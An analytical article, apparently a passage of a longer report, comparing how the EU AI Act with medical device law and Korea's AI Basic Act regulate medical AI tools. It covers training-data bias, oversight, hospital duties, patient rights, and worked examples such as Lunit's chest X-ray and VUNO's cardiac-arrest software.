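- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data.

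The melanoma company may not meet the first condition. If it can group patients well enough by the skin tone visible in its photographs, it has no strict need to record their ethnic origin.

The extension to deployers is useful because of the ban on sharing. A hospital that holds data on patients' ethnicity could run the comparison itself and send the company only the totals. The deletion rule is more awkward when a company retrains its model every few months. Each new version could be biased in a different way, so the company might have to collect the same information again to check.

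Companies can already use Article 4a, before the high-risk duties apply. The European Union wanted them to be able to find and correct bias while they prepare for those duties.

### Documents, logs and instructions

Article 11 requires the company to prepare technical documentation before selling the software. This documentation describes the software's purpose, design choices, training data, tests, security, oversight and monitoring plans. The people responsible must sign and date the test reports. The company must keep the documentation for ten years after the software goes on the market, twice as long as Korea requires companies to keep records of its five measures.

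Small and medium-sized companies can give the information on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. The July amendments extended this option to small mid-caps, which are fairly small companies that are too large to meet the EU's definition of a medium-sized business.

Under Article 12, the software must be able to record events automatically. The Act does not list what medical software should log. For the melanoma tool, useful entries would include the software version, the quality of the photograph, the score and whether the doctor accepted the result.

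A provider that controls the logs must keep them for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months is short for this tool, since a missed melanoma might not be discovered until two years later. Keeping the logs longer would help investigators, but data protection law may limit how long the company can keep records about identifiable patients.

Article 13 requires companies to give deployers instructions that cover what the software is for, how accurate it is and what could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, the instructions also include results for particular groups. In the example above, a hospital that saw only the 92% average could not know that the software was much less reliable for some of its patients.

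### Human oversight, accuracy and security

Article 14 requires companies to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. The person responsible must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its results, and ignore or reverse them. The provider must also enable users to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning in the manual seems inadequate, given how often doctors follow wrong advice in experiments. The company could instead ask dermatologists to record their own opinion before the software shows its result.

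Users should also be able to stop the system safely where appropriate. MDCG warns that interrupting a highly autonomous surgical robot at a critical moment could endanger the patient. A stop button that halts the robot immediately could then be more dangerous than one that waits until the robot reaches a safe position.

Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the software's life. If the model keeps learning, the company must guard against feedback loops. For example, if doctors took tissue samples only from moles that the software flagged, and the company retrained the model on the laboratory results, melanomas that the software missed would not appear as cancers in the new data. The model could then repeat its mistakes while seeming to improve.

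The company must also consider attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or altering photographs to cause wrong results. Under the July amendments, products that meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This does not help makers of medical devices because, as MDCG notes, the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover those devices.

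### Quality management and suppliers

Article 17 requires a quality management system with written policies and procedures for thirteen areas, including design, testing, data, record-keeping, incident reports and staff responsibilities. The company can scale the system to its size, but cannot reduce the level of protection. The July changes also let small and medium-sized companies meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked businesses. A start-up that a large device maker controls could not use this option.

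If the melanoma company built its software on another firm's image model, the two firms must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. The melanoma company needs this agreement because it is responsible for the finished product and can't describe training data it knows nothing about. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

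A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before making a high-risk system available there. Unlike Korea, the EU sets no size threshold for this requirement, so a Korean start-up with one customer in Lyon needs a representative.

### Monitoring and incident reports after the sale

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on how the software performs in use. The company can add this work to the surveillance plan that device law already requires, as long as the protection is equivalent. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

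According to MDCG, the main change to device monitoring is watching for interactions with other AI systems. For example, a phone camera's AI might smooth skin and blur the irregular edges that help diagnostic software recognise melanoma. The software could then give a wrong result even though both programs worked as designed.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, however, the Act requires reports only of incidents that breach EU rules protecting fundamental rights, while device law covers reports of physical harm.

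If the melanoma software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the company therefore reports the death under the MDR. If it discovers that the software systematically fails patients with darker skin, it may also have to report unlawful discrimination under the AI Act. But people may not recognise the discrimination as an incident, because each missed melanoma looks like an isolated mistake until someone compares results across skin tones.

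After an incident, the company must investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the software during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause. Retraining the model immediately, for example, might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Keeping a copy of the old version would reduce that risk.

If the company has reason to think the software does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the software immediately, even if no patient has been harmed.

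### Combining the AI Act and device files

The company needs only one set of technical documentation for both laws. It can also add the AI Act's requirements to its existing risk and quality management systems. The table, based mainly on MDCG's account, compares the two sets of rules.

| Subject | Already in the MDR or IVDR | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | A documented system for the whole device | Procedures for managing data and other AI-specific duties |
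| Risk management | Continuous work throughout the device's life | Risks to fundamental rights and from biased data |
| Data | Reliable clinical data that represent the intended use | Rules for training, validation and testing data |
| Traceability | Identification of each device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of how the software operates |
| People using the tool | Design that reduces errors in use | Ability to interpret, override and stop the AI |
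| Security | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against corrupted training data and models |
| Monitoring | Surveillance of safety and performance | Interactions with other AI systems |

Under Article 43(3), the notified body checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment. The amended version also makes clear that the body must assess and keep auditing the AI quality management system, which goes further than the list in MDCG's 2025 document.

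The notified body can require full access to the training, validation and testing data where necessary. It can ask the company for more tests and, if the company's tests are inadequate, must run its own where appropriate. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model.

If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the company must retrain the model before applying for a new assessment. This could be the most expensive outcome for the melanoma company, which could correct a poor manual in a week but might need a year to collect enough photographs of melanoma in darker skin. It should therefore check its data before it starts training.

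### Planning changes to a model that keeps learning

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after the sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned and described in the documentation for the original assessment. According to the MDCG, such changes should also not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR or IVDR.

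A plan for the melanoma software might allow the company to retrain the model every six months on new photographs, as long as sensitivity stays above 93% overall and 88% in each skin group. If a new version found 95% of all melanomas but only 80% of those in darker skin, the company could not release it under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to add detection of another type of skin cancer, because this would change the software's intended purpose.

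MDCG requires planned changes to be clearly specified but also adaptable as the device evolves. These aims conflict to some extent, because the notified body would have nothing definite to assess if a plan allowed any improvement, but a plan that fixed every technical setting would soon be useless. Setting limits on performance in each patient group seems a reasonable compromise, because developers could still choose how to meet them.

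The boundary between ordinary updates and substantial modifications is still uncertain. The Commission has to issue guidelines on it, and MDCG says that how they apply to medical devices will then need to be worked out. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also been working on guidance for planned changes, and the EU will probably base its own guidance on that work.

### Tools that are high-risk only under Annex III

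Articles 9 to 15 also apply to software that is high-risk only because Annex III lists its use, but the assessment is often much lighter.

| | Device that is high-risk under Article 6(1) only | Triage software or insurer's model outside device law | Software listed only under biometrics in Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses it? | Notified body | The provider | The provider or a notified body |
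| Must the provider register it in the AI Act database? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which law covers the report of a death? | Device law | Usually the AI Act | Usually the AI Act |

Providers of triage and insurance software check their own quality systems and technical documentation. They also check that their design and monitoring of the software match the documentation. No outside expert reviews the result before launch, although authorities can investigate later. The Commission can use delegated acts to extend checks by notified bodies to these systems.

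The rule is stricter for biometric systems, which providers can assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. A tool that uses the way people walk to sort them by disease stage could therefore need an outside check even if it is not a medical device.

An insurer regulated under EU financial services law can satisfy most of Article 17 by following the governance rules that already apply to it, but it still needs the AI Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring and incident reports. This division is sensible because financial rules protect an insurer's solvency and customers but were not written to detect wrong cancer predictions.

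### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, the company must describe its own solution in detail and persuade the notified body that it meets the requirements. For a requirement as vague as "sufficiently representative", two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same data.

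The European standards organisations were working on data and bias standards when MDCG published its answers in June 2025. Those standards were still late in July 2026, when the European Union told the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. These joint standards should build on the recognised standards for each law, so they are unlikely to be ready before those are.

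If the standards remain late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which have the same legal effect. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside product laws. That leaves device makers twelve months to use the guidelines before their duties begin, a short time for a product that needs new clinical data.

Notified bodies may be a second bottleneck. The July regulation lets bodies already approved under product laws also assess AI, provided authorities have checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

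The power ends about six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so a body that applies on the last day would need an answer within six months to be ready on time. The regulation allows a single application under both laws only where the product law provides for one, and it does not guarantee a quick decision.

No one can yet know how many notified bodies will be ready, because many may not apply for designation until 2027 or later. A manufacturer should ask its notified body when it intends to apply and for which kinds of AI. Designations use codes for the product law and the technology, so a body qualified to assess image analysis may not be qualified to assess generative AI.

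### Selling an existing model after the deadline

The July amendments reversed an important part of MDCG's advice on products already on sale. In 2025, MDCG applied the deadline to each individual product, so a copy sold after the deadline would have had to comply even if the company had sold identical copies for years. Under the amended Article 111(2), whether a copy must comply depends on when that type and model was first lawfully sold.

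If the melanoma company sells one copy in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, but a competitor that launches similar software in September 2028 must meet them all. This gives companies a reason to launch early, perhaps before they have tested the software as much as they would like. Device law limits this risk, because even the earlier product needs an MDR certificate.

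Retraining the model could count as a significant design change and end an older product's exemption. A company whose software has been assessed under the AI Act can make the changes planned in that assessment, but older products have never been assessed under the Act. Their manufacturers may have to choose between updating the model and keeping the exemption, which could discourage improvements that patients need.

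### How large the fines can be

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the provider's duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information. In each case, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized companies. In July 2026, the EU extended the lower limit to small mid-caps.

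| Company | Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine for breaching provider duties | Maximum fine for misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturer | €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Small company | €8 million | €240,000 | €80,000 |

Without the July change, the small mid-cap could have been fined up to €15 million for breaching provider duties. Even the small company's maximum fine is more than ten times Korea's cap of 30 million won.

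These are maximum fines, and actual fines should usually be lower. Authorities must consider the harm, the number of people affected, whether the company acted deliberately, and how far it cooperated. For medical devices, the authority that supervises the device market normally enforces the AI Act too, so one regulator can examine breaches of both the Act and medical device law.

### The dispute over duplication

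The MDCG's account gives some support to manufacturers who object to proving the same thing under both the MDR and the AI Act. The MDCG expects clinical data to represent patients by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, and links this to the data used to train and test the model. A careful manufacturer following the MDR should therefore have found the melanoma software's poor result in darker skin even without the AI Act.

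The European Union accepted part of the complaint when it let the Commission limit overlapping duties. But the July regulation contains no estimate of what the overlap costs, so it is difficult to judge how much companies would save if the Commission removed particular duties.

The main counterargument is in the AI Act's preamble, which describes the Act as adding to product laws "without duplicating them" because it deals with risks specific to AI. Device law focuses on whether the finished product is safe and works. The AI Act also regulates how the company chose its training data, and lets a notified body require retraining if those data are inadequate.

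Each side is right about some of the duties. Those on quality management and monitoring overlap heavily with device law, and a company gains little by describing the same complaints procedure twice. The requirements for automatic logs and protection against automation bias have much weaker equivalents in device law. Combining the files saves writing, but testing a model on more groups of patients and training a notified body's staff take just as long.

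The Commission has to decide by August 2027 which duties to limit. It would help to ask manufacturers what each duty costs, because a total would mix repeated paperwork with new safety tests. If most of the cost came from repeated documents and audits, the Commission could cut those without changing the rules on training data. If it came from collecting photographs of patients whom developers had previously left out, that would be evidence that the AI Act requires something device law had not achieved.

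## What hospitals must do and what patients are told

In the EU, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system has duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. In Korea, a hospital that buys the same tool usually has no duties under the AI Basic Act, because MSIT treats it as a user rather than an AI business. Neither law gives patients many rights. Under the EU AI Act, a patient whose cancer was missed by a high-risk device can have fewer rights than someone scored by an insurer's model.

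### A hospital's duties under Article 26

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis alert, a class IIb device that scores inpatients from their vital signs. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. MDCG points out that a "user" under the MDR is any health professional or lay person who uses a device, so the nurse who reads the alert is a user but not normally the deployer.

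The July amendments did not change Article 26. The table lists the article's main duties, based on Osborne Clarke's marked copy of the Act, and illustrates them with invented examples.

| Duty | What it could mean for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Staff do not use the alert on children if it is meant only for adults |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | A trained nurse on each shift may dismiss an alert without asking permission |
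| Keep input data relevant and sufficiently representative, where the hospital controls them | Staff count each patient's breaths instead of estimating |
| Monitor the tool and inform the provider where relevant | The hospital compares alerts with confirmed sepsis cases every month |
| Keep logs under its control for at least six months | The hospital saves each alert and the response to it |
| Cooperate with the authorities | The hospital gives investigators its monitoring results |

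A hospital could easily breach the duty on input data without noticing. If busy staff enter a breathing rate of 16 for most patients, the alert loses an early sign of sepsis even though the software works as designed, and the manufacturer can't fix the problem remotely.

The hospital must also suspend use of the alert, and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, if it has reason to think the alert could endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions. Article 26 makes no exception for a tool that still helps most patients. If the alert misses sepsis in people on dialysis, switching it off for the whole hospital could leave other cases undetected. A hospital should therefore have a manual scoring routine ready before it relies on the alert.

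After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act limits device makers' reports to breaches of fundamental rights, but Article 26 does not limit hospitals' reports in this way, so a hospital would be wise to report a death to the authorities as well as to the manufacturer.

A hospital that breaches Article 26 faces the same maximum fines as a provider, but each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

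### When the duties start

Article 26 applies to the sepsis alert from August 2028 and to Annex III systems from December 2027. The exemption for models already on sale also covers hospitals, because Article 111(2), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers. A private hospital that buys an exempt model in 2029 may therefore have no Article 26 duties for it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption lasts only until August 2030.

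The Commission's new power to limit overlapping duties does not apply to Article 26. This is sensible because the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers and would be a poor substitute for rules on how hospitals use AI.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not a tool is high-risk. These measures must take into account the patients on whom staff will use the AI. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty in July, so hospitals no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding. A short course on the sepsis alert's known weaknesses would probably count, even if some nurses remembered little of it a year later.

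### Rights that come only with Annex III

Some of the AI Act's rules for deployers apply only to systems whose use is listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. If a public hospital uses software that is not a medical device to rank emergency patients, it must tell them that a high-risk AI system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Article 26(11) does not prescribe a form for this notice, so a sign at the reception desk might be enough for patients who can read it.

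Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision that the deployer based on such a system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. An insurer might have to tell an applicant that its model predicted a 12% chance of serious illness, and that it charges more above 10%. It would not have to reveal every calculation inside the model.

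The triage hospital must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the software. Article 27 requires this of public-law bodies and of private organisations that provide public services. A private hospital that treats patients for the public health service is therefore likely to need an assessment as well. Insurers that use AI to assess or price individual life and health cover must do one even if they are entirely private. The assessment covers:

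- how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people it could affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The hospital sends the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority on a form that the AI Office must develop. In July, the EU let deployers cite or copy relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. A hospital can also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on the provider's. Reusing an assessment saves work, but the provider's would not show, for example, that a hospital has no interpreter at night and uses software that ranks patients by how they describe their pain.

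Deployers that are public authorities, or that act for them, must also register their use of an Annex III system in the EU database under Article 49. Article 27 covers a wider group of deployers, so a private hospital with a public contract may have to do the Article 27 assessment without having to register.

Article 26(8) adds that a public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the database. This ban is more sensibly read as covering only systems that must be registered under Article 49. Read literally, it could stop a public hospital from using the sepsis alert, because manufacturers do not have to register devices that are high-risk only under Article 6(1).

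### The patient and the insurance applicant

The table compares three people, assuming that each system is new enough for the high-risk rules to apply.

| AI Act protection | Patient diagnosed with a class IIb device | Patient ranked by a public hospital's triage software | Applicant scored by a private insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | No | Yes | Yes |
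| Fundamental rights assessment before first use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer registers its use | No | Yes, if the hospital is a public authority | No |
| Right to complain to a market surveillance authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A patient whose tumour the software missed has no right under the AI Act to learn what score it gave, or even that the hospital used it, although an insurance applicant can ask why a premium rose by €30 a month. The patient can still complain under Article 85, which covers any suspected breach of the Act, but patients who don't know the software was used will rarely do so.

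Hospital staff may be better informed than patients. According to the European Commission's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using any high-risk system at the workplace. The duty covers workers who will be "subject to" the system. That may not include every nurse who reads an alert, but it could include nurses whose response times the software records. The hospital would then have to tell those nurses about the sepsis alert, but would not have to tell the patients it scores.

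One argument for this division is that the Act treats medical devices mainly as products that must be safe, while Annex III mainly lists decisions about people's opportunities and rights. Another is that a patient can question a doctor, whom national medical law generally requires to explain a diagnosis and proposed treatment, while an insurance applicant often deals only with a website. But the safety checks on a device protect patients as a group and do little for a patient who wants to know why a particular result was wrong. The doctor may not know either, unless the hospital has kept the software's output.

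EU data protection law fills part of the gap. A hospital must tell patients how it uses their data, and patients can ask for a copy, including any saved risk score. They can also obtain meaningful information about the logic behind certain decisions that a computer makes alone, but these do not normally include a doctor's diagnosis. However, in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient could make the same argument about a score that doctors almost always follow, although a court might not extend the reasoning to medicine.

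The Commission has not yet settled whether a triage tool that is a class IIb medical device is high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Annex III. If it is, patients get notice and explanations, but they lose both if Article 6(1) displaces Annex III. The maker faces a similar assessment either way, so the Commission's answer matters more to patients than to companies.

Since August 2026, Article 50 has separately required deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them. A clinic whose software infers patients' emotions from their voices must therefore tell those patients now, even though the high-risk duties have not begun.

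The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Digital Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so in practice people probably cannot use the right before then.

### Hospitals, doctors and patients in Korea

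Korea's AI Basic Act places its duties on AI developers and AI-using businesses. Shin & Kim explain that it does not regulate users, meaning those who receive AI products or services. A hospital that buys stroke software is a user because it receives an AI product and supplies medical care. A doctor who buys the software for a private clinic is also a user, and the patient is an affected person.

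Whether a business is an "AI-using business" depends on what it supplies to others, so a private hospital does not qualify just by using AI. *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim, gives examples from the media industry. A company that offers a writing service built on an AI model can be an AI-using business, but one that makes its own videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user, because it supplies the videos and not the AI. The table applies the same reasoning to hospitals, and its results are estimates, not MSIT rulings.

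| What the hospital does | Status of the hospital | Status of the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Reads scans with software it bought | User | Affected person |
| Offers patients a symptom chatbot built on another company's model | AI-using business | User, and an affected person if the effect is serious |
| Sells an "AI risk report" that bought software produces, as an extra at check-ups | Uncertain | Uncertain |
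| Supplies its own diagnostic model to other hospitals | AI developer | Affected person |

It is unclear whether a hospital that sells the risk report is only a user of the AI. The hospital could say the report is part of a medical check-up, but the customer has paid specifically for the AI's result. Advertising the AI as the reason to buy the report would make it harder for the hospital to argue that it is only a user.

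The supplier of high-impact software that reads brain scans for signs of stroke has to notify only the hospital, so nobody has to tell the patient. But if a hospital's chatbot answers patients' questions and is high-impact or generative, the hospital must notify the patients, because they are its users.

Under Article 3 of the Act, affected people, including patients, should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI's final result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. This is one of the Act's basic principles. It does not specify whom a patient should ask or how soon that person must answer, and MSIT cannot fine anyone for breaching it.

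The supplier of a high-impact tool must publish the main points of its explanation plan. A patient can read these and contact the supervisor the supplier names, but only after finding out which product the hospital used. The supplier may know nothing about the patient's case and so be able to explain only how the software works in general.

Jang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean research group, thinks the Act's biggest problem is its exemption for hospitals and other organisations that use AI. In the interview *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (김성이, 2026), Jang argues that people affected by AI, such as patients who undergo AI cancer diagnosis, should have rights of their own, including a right to an explanation of the algorithm. Jang also wants affected people to take part in human rights impact assessments, with the national human rights commission involved alongside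 the ministries that promote the industry.

The criticism is strongest on patient notice. A manufacturer cannot tell a patient that a hospital is about to use its software, but the hospital could do so by adding one sentence to a form the patient already signs. The criticism is weaker as an argument for giving hospitals all the duties that companies have, because a two-doctor clinic can't examine a model's training data. The EU handles this better, since Article 26 mainly requires hospitals to do things that only they can do.

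A patient having an ordinary scan would notice little difference between Korea and the EU, because neither AI law requires hospitals to tell patients about diagnostic software that is outside Annex III of the EU's AI Act.

Korean data protection law offers patients limited help. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양승엽, 2025), a study of AI law and social security, bases the rights to consent and to know about AI on Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act. This provision lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions and refuse those that significantly affect their rights or duties. It would not normally cover a diagnosis that a doctor has reviewed.

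### Tools that EU hospitals build for themselves

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the regulation. The devices must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and the main conditions are strict:

- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
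- It justifies why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the design, purpose and performance, and gives the authorities information on request.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety requirement the device does not fully meet.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

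The IVDR has a similar exemption for laboratory devices. Exempt devices fall outside Article 6(1) because no notified body has to assess them. Unless Annex III applies, a hospital that builds its own sepsis alert therefore avoids the provider's high-risk duties and Article 26. But a hospital that buys a similar alert has to assign oversight, keep logs and monitor the tool.

The condition on equivalent devices could make the exemption temporary. A hospital may have a good justification while no company sells an alert that works for its transplant patients. If a suitable product later reaches the market, the hospital will have to show why its own model is still necessary. Sharing the model can also end the exemption, which covers use at two sites of one hospital company but not at a separately incorporated hospital.

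If the hospital builds a triage model instead, it is both provider and deployer of a high-risk system. Patients scored by that model have rights to notice and an explanation, unlike patients scored by the hospital's sepsis model.

A hospital can also become the provider of a tool it bought. Under Article 25, it takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by retraining it on local patients, and the system remains high-risk. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. Few hospitals could do a manufacturer's work even with that help, so most would do better to ask the manufacturer to retrain the model.

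### Whether Korean hospitals "provide" the AI they build

It is unclear how Korean law applies to a hospital that builds its own model, because the definitions of an AI developer and an AI-using business both depend on providing AI. A hospital that builds a readmission model and uses it only on its own wards may fit neither definition, since it didn't get the model from another party and doesn't provide it to one.

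Kang Ji-won raised this problem at the November seminar with the example of a lender, ZDNet Korea reports. A financial company that screens applicants with its own AI could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang called this reading out of step with reality, because people have to know about the AI before they can challenge its result or seek a remedy. Kang asked for clearer definitions to prevent that reading, but did not say that the Act exempts internal AI.

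A hospital could easily make the same argument by saying that it provides treatment. It could add that the Act, as Eichen describes its definition, covers businesses related to the AI industry, and that running wards is not such a business.

The exception from the notice duty for purely internal AI, however, suggests that the government expected the Act to cover at least some internal AI, since companies would not otherwise need the exception. But the exception may be meant only for companies that also sell AI. Even if the Act does cover internal AI, this would not help patients much, because a hospital that accepted that its readmission model was covered could still claim the exception and tell them nothing.

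If a hospital buys a high-impact model, the supplier must manage its risks, keep records and name a supervisor. The AI Basic Act may require none of this if the hospital builds the same model itself, possibly with a smaller team and less testing. This difference is hard to defend on safety grounds. The EU also treats in-house tools more leniently, but Article 5(5) still requires the hospital to publish a declaration and review how the device performs.

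MSIT is rewriting its guidelines and could make them clearer by stating whether care based on a hospital's own model counts as an AI service. Asking whether the software's results affect people outside the organisation would be a better test than asking who owns it. A model that helps decide which patients go home would then not be internal, unlike one that forecasts how many gloves the hospital needs.

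## Six tools classified under both laws

All six hypothetical tools except the hospital's own readmission model are high-risk AI systems in the EU. None is clearly high-impact AI in Korea, although the triage tool and the insurer's model come close.

The Korean results are estimates of how MSIT would classify each tool under its current guideline, and a court could disagree. The EU results assume that the tool uses AI and that the exemption for models already on sale does not apply. High confidence means the result would change only if the law or the tool's purpose changed. Low confidence means two careful lawyers could reach different answers from the same facts.

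### Suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays

Lunit, a Korean company, sells a tool of this kind called INSIGHT CXR. Beudamed's *Lunit INSIGHT CXR*, a copy of the product's entry in the EU device database, lists it as class IIa and available in 17 EU countries. Incepto's *Insight CXR*, a product page for hospitals, gives the same class and names BSI as the notified body. For Korea, *Trends in the Approval and Quality Management of Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices* (Lim, Heo and Yun, 2022) lists Lunit's chest X-ray software as class 2. The paper predates the Digital Medical Products Act, so MFDS may have reclassified the software since.

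Lunit's product is in class IIa, while EU guidance puts software that diagnoses melanoma from images in class III. The classes differ because of what the manufacturer claims. Lunit describes its product as an aid to detecting, locating and characterising suspicious findings, and Incepto warns doctors not to rely on it alone. The hypothetical tool gives a probability of cancer for each area it marks, which is closer to a diagnosis, so a notified body might put it in class IIb or III.

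*Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* reports how INSIGHT CXR performed in ordinary use at a hospital that has run it on every chest X-ray since March 2021. The retrospective study covered patients from non-respiratory clinics in whom the software had flagged a lung nodule. Among those whom doctors sent for a CT scan, 71.5% had a true nodule and 7% had lung cancer. Doctors chose whom to scan, so the share of true nodules among all flagged patients could be lower. The study also can't show how many cancers the software missed, because it included only flagged patients.

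In Korea, the tool is probably not high-impact, because it is a class 2 device and a doctor interprets the image, although a missed cancer can kill. Bizhankook describes Lunit's and VUNO's products as a first generation of medical AI that leaves the final judgment to medical staff. This classification is only moderately certain, partly because the doctor is not always a radiologist. At the study hospital, the software attached its result to the X-ray so that the attending physician could see it immediately. An orthopaedic surgeon who ordered the image before an operation may be less able than a radiologist to reject a wrong result. The tool could be high-impact in Korea if it cleared normal images without a doctor looking at them.

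In the EU, the tool is very likely high-risk under Article 6(1). This would change only if device law moved such software into class I.

The two laws differ most in their duties on training data. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* reports that Lunit developed version 3.1.1.0 on 146,717 X-rays from Seoul National University Hospital. Under the AI Act's data rules, a notified body could ask whether images from one Korean hospital represent patients in Romania or Spain. Incepto cites a validation study from Edinburgh, which could help show that the software works on European patients but doesn't change the data it was trained on. In Korea, MFDS reviews the clinical evidence, and the AI Basic Act adds a duty to describe the training data only if the tool is high-impact.

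Lunit may not face that question as soon as the high-risk duties begin, because they don't apply to a model already on the EU market until its design changes significantly. The study hospital's version detected eight types of abnormality, and its successor, CXR4, detects 12 (Lunit, 2025). A similar upgrade after August 2028 could well count as a significant change.

### Cardiac arrest or sepsis on the ward

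DeepCARS, from the Korean company VUNO, uses four vital signs (blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature) to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest within the next 24 hours. VUNO announced its MFDS approval in August 2021 (VUNO, 2021) and its certification under the MDR in May 2025 (VUNO, 2025), so the company can sell it in both markets. According to MedTech Spectrum's *VUNO Partners with European Firms to Advance DeepCARS Market Entry in Europe* (2025), VUNO signed an agreement with an Austrian and a German firm that October to enter the European market.

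The device class of DeepCARS is an estimate. In the EU, class IIb seems the most likely. *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare* puts AI that monitors vital signs in that class. Class III is possible because staff use the forecast to decide on treatment for patients who could die. The product needs a notified body in either class, so the AI Act result is the same. In Korea, class 2 or 3 is most likely. The product's approval doesn't show which, because some class 2 devices need approval too.

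*Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested DeepCARS on 55,083 patients at four Korean teaching hospitals over three months. The lead author works for VUNO. The researchers compared DeepCARS with older warning scores, including the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. They ran all the systems at the same time to test whether each could predict a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

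| Measure | DeepCARS | NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.869 | 0.767 |
| Alarms at equal sensitivity, with NEWS as 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that led to a clinical response | 21.6% | 10.3% |
| Patients identified 15 hours before deterioration | 38.7% | 26.5% |

The area under the curve is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a case that ends in deterioration than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DeepCARS did better on every measure, but nearly four in five of its alarms led to no clinical response.

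A later trial helps with the Korean question of how far staff intervene in practice. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,906 admissions with a DeepCARS alert at one hospital, where staff could choose whether to act on the alert. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of these admissions. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of that group and 2.07% of the rest. The trial was not randomised, so the difference may partly reflect which patients staff chose to treat. Several of the researchers work for VUNO.

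The trial supports both sides of the Korean argument. Staff took no action within a day in about half the cases, so they were clearly not just following the alerts. But the published rates imply about 46 arrests among patients with an alert and about 23 among the much larger group without one, so staff had no alert to review for roughly a third of the arrests.

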